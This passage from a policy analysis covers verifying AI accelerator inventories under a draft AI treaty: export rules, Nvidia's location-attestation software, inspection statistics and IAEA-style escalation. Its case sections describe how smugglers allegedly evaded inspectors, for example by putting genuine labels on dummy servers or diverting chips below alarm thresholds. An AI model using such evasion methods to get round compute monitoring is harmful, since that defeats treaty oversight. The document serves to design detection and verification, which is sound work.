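Chips that comply with the rule when delivered can later require a license even if they never move. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the license requirement applies to the chips regardless of who first exported them. If a data center takes on a large Chinese customer three years after delivery, it will need a license. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days from the rule's effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. A registry that records only movements and sales would miss a change in customers.

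The rule may still improve private record-keeping. Katten advises data centers to track the computing power they allocate to each group of related customers and to write audit rights into their contracts. Treaty inspectors would want the same records to check how an operator uses its declared chips.

### Malaysia's missing list of buyers

Countries that diverted chips pass through may have much less information than Washington does. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. On 1 December, he told parliament that the government lacked the basic data to enforce the new American restrictions. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He asked the United States for a list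 of buyers so Malaysia could create registry records and monitor whether anyone shipped the equipment elsewhere.

Malaysia is a real example of the problem of the first declaration. It can require data centers to disclose their chips, but its customs officers don't know which importers to ask. A list from the sellers would give them names to compare with the disclosures.

The US government should build up such a list for new shipments through license applications and monthly reports. For chips that arrived earlier, Malaysia would also need records from Nvidia and server makers.

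Asking for both imports and power use makes sense. Suppose an operator disclosed 10,000 H100s and a site power draw of 20 megawatts. At 1.2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the declared chips would account for 12 megawatts. The other 8 megawatts could supply about 6,700 more H100s, so officials would have a reason to visit. The comparison would not help them find boxed chips waiting for shipment to another country, which may be the chips most at risk of diversion.

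Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November that the government tracks the advanced chips used in the country and knows "exactly how they are deployed within data centres", according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia, Both Pledge Compliance*, an article on a news aggregator. He also offered to help the United States carry out checks. Outsiders have only the government's own statements as evidence of how complete its tracking is.

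Singapore also shows that sales records can be misleading about where chips are. According to 2025 figures, Nvidia attributed 22% of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but buyers used only about 1% of the chips there. Wong said that the vast majority of chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. A registry based on billing addresses would therefore assign a large share of Nvidia's chips to the wrong country. To avoid this, a registry has to record delivery addresses, and someone at each address has to confirm the delivery.

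### Nvidia's monitoring software

Nvidia can check far more chips through software than through visits. Its Fleet Intelligence service uses a small program that operators install on their servers. The program reports power use, workload, memory traffic, temperature, errors and software settings. Nvidia says the program can't change how a chip runs. The company presented the service in December 2025 as an optional maintenance tool.

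Inspectors would care most about whether the service can establish a chip's identity and location. Nvidia's newer accelerators support attestation, meaning they can give signed replies. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia planned to offer its location-checking feature first on Blackwell chips, which have more security features for attestation than the earlier Hopper and Ampere generations. Nvidia was still considering what it could do for the older chips. By its chief executive's figures, a Blackwell-only check would have left out more than half of the Hopper and Blackwell chips shipped outside China.

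The software estimates location from the time a chip takes to answer a message from one of Nvidia's servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Kuala Lumpur and Shanghai are roughly 3,800 kilometres apart, so a round trip between a server in Kuala Lumpur and a chip in Shanghai takes at least about 38 milliseconds. If a signed reply arrives in 5 milliseconds, the chip that signed it is within 500 kilometres of the server. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip appear farther away but can't make a distant chip appear close. The method works well only when Nvidia has a server near where the chip should be.

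Critics of the original scheme objected mainly that it was voluntary, since a company that planned to smuggle chips would not install the program. Nvidia has partly addressed this with a mandate dated 30 November 2026 for companies outside the United States whose main business is renting out AI computing. The mandate does not cover other owners, such as universities, manufacturers and American cloud companies.

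Fleet Intelligence now covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That many would fill a large data center, but 100,000 is only 1.4% of the seven million Hopper and Blackwell accelerators that Nvidia had shipped by late 2025.

Even with full coverage, officials would have to decide what to do about chips that stop reporting. At the server fault rate in *InfiniteHBD*, faults could keep about 3,800 chips in a 100,000-GPU fleet from reporting at any moment, and a stolen rack of 72 would be hard to notice among them. The software can narrow the search, but someone still has to check in person on the chips that aren't reporting.

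Critics also object to relying on Nvidia, which writes the software, runs the service that receives the reports, and earns its money from the customers it is monitoring. If it overlooked a large customer's missing chips, outsiders would struggle to find out. A treaty body would need direct access to the signed replies, and independent experts would have to examine the code and how Nvidia creates the keys.

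Some governments may not accept the software. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A treaty that included China would probably need a system that both China and the United States had helped to design.

### Genuine labels on dummy servers

Nvidia and server makers also check hardware in person after delivery. The clearest warning about such visits is a 2026 US indictment involving servers made by the American company Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that the defendants arranged for servers with restricted Nvidia chips to go to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to the Justice Department, they then put genuine labels on dummy servers so that inspectors would believe the real ones had not been moved.

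If the allegations are true, the inspectors had a correct list and found a matching label for each server they checked. Neither a larger sample nor a better registry would have helped, because the numbers on the labels were real and belonged to the right buyer.

A signed reply or a speed test could have exposed the dummies. But a stored server isn't running, so its owner can plausibly say there is nothing to read electronically. Some owners would also object to strangers unpacking new equipment and switching it on.

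A registry could also exploit a weakness in the alleged method. Moving a label doesn't change the electronic identifiers of the accelerators inside the real server. If an accelerator in China later sent its identifier to a monitoring service, or a repair workshop there read it, the registry could see that the chip's server was supposedly in a warehouse elsewhere. To avoid this, smugglers would have to keep the chips away from Nvidia's software and honest repair shops for as long as they used them.

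### Megaspeed

Officials and Nvidia have both checked Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations about the purchase of servers. In June 2025, the United States carried out a post-shipment verification at the company's site, a visit to check whether exported goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. Singapore has cited the visit as an example of cooperation but has not said what the visitors found.

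Nvidia says it counted every GPU, but investigations have continued. The US Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation into potential chip smuggling, according to NPR's *Nvidia's board of directors brings Jensen Huang back as CEO* (2026). Megaspeed told NPR that its business is legitimate and lawful and that it is carrying out an internal investigation. In November 2026, the US government blacklisted several entities affiliated with Megaspeed, The Straits Times reported. Blacklisting restricts trade with a company, but it is an administrative decision, not a court's finding of guilt.

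Nvidia's count and the investigators' suspicions could both be well founded. A full count shows that the chips were present when they were counted, but not where they were a month earlier, whether the buyer told customs the truth, or which companies used them over the internet. The count's reliability also depends heavily on how Nvidia confirmed each chip's identity, because a count of labels would be vulnerable to the method that prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case.

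Nvidia also had a stake in the result, because missing chips would have raised questions about its own sales. That concern grew in November 2026, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports that he had had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US intelligence services reportedly believe that the former executive passed information to Beijing, according to IndustryWeek's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. China denies the allegations. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and President Trump said that, according to the attorney general, the government has no evidence of unlawful conduct by him. A committee of independent directors is still investigating whether a foreign intelligence effort targeted him.

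Nvidia's count would be more credible if someone without a commercial interest had repeated it, though none of this suggests that it was wrong. Nvidia could make repeating it easier by giving investigators the list of identifiers, the dates of its visits and the method it used to read each chip. Investigators could then check a few hundred chips instead of recounting them all.

### A rack in Shanghai

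In November 2026, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte worked in the opposite direction, tracing a 72-chip rack in Shanghai to a buyer in Malaysia. Baker's proposal includes a similar search for undeclared chips.

The trace shows that a manufacturer's records can connect a rack in one country to a buyer in another. It doesn't establish who moved the rack to China or whether the buyer knew. The buyer could have resold it to a company that resold it again, and Gigabyte's records might cover only the first sale. A registry that required both sides to confirm each resale would let investigators follow the chain further.

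The success also depended on somebody finding the rack. Its 72 accelerators have roughly the computing power of 180 H100s, so they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 65 days at their rated speed. A rack in a private Chinese data center could do this without an outsider seeing it, and the seller's records would still place it in Malaysia. One discovery is also very weak evidence of the total, because nobody knows what share of diverted racks are found.

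Gigabyte's trace and the Malaysian minister's complaint came within weeks of each other. The company could name a Malaysian buyer of restricted equipment while Malaysia's government said it didn't know who the importers were. Requiring manufacturers to send their delivery records to the importing country's customs service would close that gap cheaply, though companies would want limits on who could see their customers' names.

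### Is diversion negligible?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 made up about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time. The low end of its range is more than 1%, which is enough to reach the draft treaty's training limit in about an hour at rated speed. These estimates conflict with Nvidia's position that the diversion of its chips is negligible.

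Both positions rest on weak evidence. Nvidia knows the most about the customers it visits and the machines that run its software, and a smuggler would try to avoid both the visits and the software. Epoch AI has to guess what share of smuggling the authorities detect. The criminal cases can't settle the matter, because investigators choose targets they already suspect.

Testing a random sample would give a much better answer than the disputed estimates. Suppose Nvidia and the server makers listed every accelerator they had delivered to Southeast Asia, and inspectors picked 300 at random and tested each one electronically. If all 300 were present and genuine, the inspectors could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the listed chips were missing. If 5% of the listed chips were missing, the inspectors would expect to find about 15 missing from the sample. They would need permission to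 enter sites in several countries, but the testing itself would cost little compared with the chips.

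## When does a mismatch point to diversion?

Inspectors who check every chip at a large data center will almost always find some that don't match the list, even if the operator is honest. A mismatch starts to look like diversion when the operator can't document an innocent explanation, and it becomes dangerous when the missing chips provide enough computing power to break the agreement. No treaty has set either threshold, so inspectors would have to work from proposals, statistics and the IAEA's practice.

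### Why some mismatches are certain

If an operator gets only one entry in 10,000 wrong, a list of 72,000 chips would have about seven errors, and the chance of a perfect list would be about one in 1,300.

Audits of ordinary computer equipment have found far worse records. In 2007, the US Government Accountability Office tested samples of IT equipment at four Department of Veterans Affairs locations and estimated that 6% to 28% of the listed items were missing. At 6%, a 72,000-chip site would be missing 4,320 chips. A well-run data center should do much better, because accelerators stay in racks behind locked doors and software can list them every night. But no public audit seems to give an error rate for accelerators.

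Shops have even less accurate records. In *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (2008), DeHoratius and Raman found errors in 65% of nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one retailer. That figure is a poor guide to chips because each record gave the quantity of a product and counted as wrong if it was off by one unit, and because customers handle and steal shop stock.

An inspecting body would therefore have to measure the error rate for chips itself, probably during its first round of inspections.

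### How many missing chips would matter

One way to set a significant quantity for chips is to ask how many it would take to complete a prohibited training run before anyone noticed they were gone:

chips = operations in the run ÷ (operations per chip per day × days before detection)

An H100 at its rated 16-bit speed needs about 11,700 days to perform 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues get the same result by assuming the chip runs 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, at half its maximum rate. They call this realistic but optimistic. Their draft treaty requires countries to update their chip registers at least every 90 days, so 90 days is a reasonable time to assume before detection. The table compares the results with other candidates.

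| Candidate | H100s | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ operations in 90 days | 13 | 2.5 years |
| Largest cluster the draft treaty leaves unmonitored | 16 | 2 years |
| 10²⁴ operations in 90 days | 130 | 90 days |
| A run the size of DeepSeek-R1's (about 4 × 10²⁴) in 90 days | 520 | 23 days |
| US limit on remote access (12 million TPP) | 758 | 15 days |
| Baker's lower assumption | 10,000 | 28 hours |
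| Baker's upper assumption | 100,000 | 3 hours |

The candidates differ so much because they come from rules with different purposes. The first row reflects the draft treaty's stricter limit of 10²³ operations on further training of models that existed before the agreement. Sixteen missing H100s could reach that limit in 73 days.

Scher and colleagues set the limit for unmonitored clusters at 16 H100-equivalents, partly to spare hobbyists and because smaller clusters are hard to find. They accept that the limit may have to fall to eight. It is not an allowance for missing chips, because the draft forbids owners from combining small stocks into a larger cluster or rotating them among sites to avoid monitoring.

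The US limit of 12 million TPP applies to rented computing. When the export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced the rule, it didn't claim that computing becomes dangerous at that level.

Baker aims to detect "many" chips at undeclared locations but doesn't define "many". His range of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, each used for a year, comes from his estimate of inspection costs. Even 10,000 H100s could perform about 300 times the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in a year. A detection threshold of 10,000 chips would suit an agreement that restricted only the largest training runs.

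For an agreement with the draft's limits, 130 H100s is a more useful starting point because it follows from the rule that inspectors have to enforce. It also shows the value of frequent checks, since the significant quantity would rise to 390 if inspectors would notice a loss within a month and fall to 32 if they took a year.

The quantity should apply to a whole country, or to all countries that might pool their chips. If each of 100 sites could lose 130 H100s without raising concern, the total loss could reach 13,000. Baker similarly notes in a footnote that "many" must mean a lower number in each part of the verification problem than in the whole, or the accepted errors will add up to too much.

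### Why a fixed number loses its meaning

A significant quantity fixed at 130 chips would become more lenient with each faster generation of hardware. For the accelerators used in NVL72 racks, the equivalent loss would be 52 chips, less than one rack.

A limit set in TPP allows fewer chips if they are faster. The US limit allows 758 H100s but only about 570 chips rated just under 21,000 TPP. In January 2026, BIS agreed to consider certain exports to China case by case for chips below that 21,000 ceiling.

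But TPP doesn't measure memory. The US limit allows as many H200s as H100s, according to The Vanguard USA, although an H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and an H100 has 80. The draft treaty's separate memory limit would catch a cluster of ten H200s, while its computing limit alone would allow 16.

Neither measure accounts for better algorithms. Suppose the computation needed to train an equally capable model halves each year. After three years, 16 H100s, or six or seven of the faster chips, could do in 90 days what once took 130 H100s. The draft treaty would restrict AI research to slow this progress. It would also let the head of its technical body lower the training limits and the cluster size immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

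Lowering the significant quantity also makes inspections harder. At a 72,000-chip site, inspectors need about 1,640 random checks for a 95% chance of detecting 130 missing chips, but about 28,300 to detect six. At that point they would need trustworthy electronic readings from the whole site.

### False alarms and missed diversions

Suppose a site reads all its chips' identifiers every month. When it closes the books, an average of ten chips are still unexplained because of late receipts or undiscovered clerical mistakes. If these errors are independent, the monthly number of unexplained chips follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. Suppose the operator then secretly takes six chips in one month.

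| Unexplained chips needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm at an honest site | False alarms a year at 100 honest sites | Chance of missing the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30% | 364 | 7% |
| 16 | 5% | 58 | 46% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 4 | 86% |

Raising the threshold spares inspectors false alarms but lets an operator take more chips unnoticed. Even at the middle threshold, most alarms would be false. If one site in 100 were taking six chips a month, the 99 honest sites would cause about five alarms a month, and the dishonest site would cause one about every two months. Only about one alarm in ten would come from the dishonest site, so an alarm should lead to questions rather than an accusation.

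Better records help more than any choice of threshold. If the average monthly mismatch at an honest site fell from ten chips to two, inspectors could set the alarm at six. It would go off at an honest site in fewer than 2% of months and would never miss a theft of six chips.

### Six chips a month

An operator that knows the threshold can stay below it. Six missing chips a month at one site add up to 72 in a year, enough to fill an NVL72 rack. The same rate at 100 sites adds up to 7,200 chips in a year. If they were NVL72 accelerators, they would have the computing power of 18,000 H100s and could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 16 hours.

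Inspectors can catch this by adding up the monthly results, because honest errors partly cancel out from month to month while the stolen chips accumulate. The six chips stolen in one month are about twice the standard deviation of 3.2, but the 72 stolen over a year are more than six times the annual standard deviation of 11. If inspectors set an annual alarm at 139 unexplained chips, they would flag an honest site about 5% of the time and miss the theft less than once in a million.

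Inspectors don't have to wait a year if they use a cumulative sum test, which factories use to spot small changes in quality. Each month, they add the number of unexplained chips to a running score and subtract 13, which is halfway between the average of ten they would expect without a theft and the 16 they would expect with one. If the score falls below zero, they reset it to zero. If it reaches ten, they investigate.

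For example, if the site reports 14, 17, 12, 18 and 16 unexplained chips in five successive months, the score is 1, 5, 4, 9 and then 12. The alarm goes off in the fifth month, although no single month reached 20. On average, this test would catch the theft in about four months, while the monthly alarm at 20 would take more than seven. The two tests would raise a similar number of false alarms.

If an operator with 100 sites took two chips a month from each, the loss would be very hard to see at any one site. But the total across all sites would rise from about 1,000 unexplained chips a month to about 1,200. The standard deviation of that total is only 32, so the extra 200 would stand out immediately. Inspectors should therefore add up the results for each owner and each country as well as for each site.

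These tests depend on knowing the average mismatch at honest sites. If that average is 12 per site, 100 honest sites will also report a total mismatch of 1,200. An operator could deliberately keep poor records in the first year to raise its baseline. Inspectors could make that harder by comparing the operator with similar ones and basing the average only on mismatches they had confirmed were innocent.

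Identifiers also allow a simpler test that nuclear inspectors can't use on powders and liquids. Every missing chip stays on a list until somebody produces the chip, a receipt from its new holder or a certificate of destruction. Entries caused by late paperwork eventually clear, but entries for stolen chips remain. If innocent mismatches clear within three months, an operator that took six chips a month for a year would end the year with 54 entries more than three months old. The draft treaty similarly counts broken chips as working until the technical body has certified their destruction.

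### From a mismatch to a finding

The IAEA calls an inconsistency in the records, or between the records and what inspectors see, a discrepancy. If it involves a significant quantity or more, the agency treats it as a possible sign of diversion. A chip agreement could use the same distinction and investigate in steps:

1. **Correct the records.** The operator looks for typing errors, unrecorded swaps and chips in the wrong rack, and enters corrections.
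2. **Ask for documents.** The operator supplies the shipping list, repair sheet or replacement notice for each chip that is still missing.
3. **Recount.** Inspectors read the identifiers again at the places where the chips should be, preferably with a different method.
4. **Widen the sample.** They check more chips of the same model, in the same hall or from the same delivery, to see whether the problem goes further.
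5. **Visit the other party.** They go to the buyer, workshop or warehouse named in the documents and ask to see the chips.
6. **Report to the governing body.** If the chips are still missing, the inspectors report how many there are, how fast they are and how long they have been gone.

The six unexplained chips in the invented ledger would have gone to the recount, because the workshop and the maker had already accounted for the others. Inspectors would pay more attention if all six were working chips of the newest model, or if the same employee had signed for each of them. Honest mistakes tend to be more varied and often leave unexpected chips as well as missing ones.

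Documents are most useful when inspectors can compare them with evidence from someone else. Baker writes that Syria told the IAEA some material was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as filtering acid. Iran claimed no activity had taken place at a suspected site, but satellite images contradicted this. Both cases involved suspected undeclared activities rather than a failed stock count, but inspectors could expose a false story about missing chips in the same way.

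Some governments don't answer inquiries. A chip agreement could discourage this by stopping new deliveries until the operator responds. According to National Law Review, the US remote-access rule similarly holds up exports to a data center that withholds details of its customers.

At the last step, the IAEA's Board of Governors can report a country to the UN Security Council if inspectors are unable to verify that there has been no diversion. The IAEA's standard agreement doesn't require proof that the country diverted material. This rule would suit chips well, because inspectors may be able to show that 500 chips are missing without ever finding out where they went.

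The draft treaty has a faster timetable for disputes between countries. The accused country has to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. But about 2,300 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in five days, so inspectors should carry out several of the steps at once when a loss is that large.

If clarification fails, another country can ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The accused country must give access within 24 hours of approval, and each country can receive at most 20 such inspections a year. But the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it.

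Even without a formal veto, politics can discourage inspectors from using strong powers. Baker reports that the IAEA rarely carries out special inspections because governments widely see them as appropriate only when credible evidence of a violation already exists. Inspectors should therefore have a routine right to do recounts and visit other declared sites without asking the council.

### A strict rule or a tolerance

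If an agreement treated every missing identifier as a breach, almost every honest site would be in breach every month, on the figures above. Operators would have a reason to hide small mistakes, and governments would soon stop taking breaches seriously. A rival government could also use a clerk's error as a pretext for leaving the agreement. The rule would, however, be clear, and it would leave no number of chips that an operator could divert without being in breach.

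Inspectors could instead ignore mismatches below some number, but an operator could treat that number as a quota. If inspectors ignored up to five missing chips a month at each site, an operator with 100 sites could take 6,000 a year. Companies do plan around published limits, often legally. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), published the day the US limit took effect, advises companies with several data centers to consider whether the limit applies to them jointly, and to consider separating the computing they provide to restricted customers from the rest.

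The operator should have to account for every missing identifier, however few, and no entry should be dropped from the open list because it is old or small. The IAEA already investigates any discrepancy at sites with countable items. A finding of violation should require something more serious, such as a loss close to the significant quantity, a pattern across several sites, false documents or a refusal to cooperate.

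This would create a lot of work, but probably a manageable amount. With ten unexplained chips a month at each of 100 sites, there would be 12,000 cases a year. If each took two hours, about 14 full-time staff could handle them. Most cases would end when a late receipt arrived.

Operators could still hope that inspectors would accept weak explanations for small losses. To discourage this, inspectors could pick some small mismatches at random and investigate them fully, including a visit to the other party. An operator would then risk a full investigation each time it stole six chips, even if it never set off an alarm.
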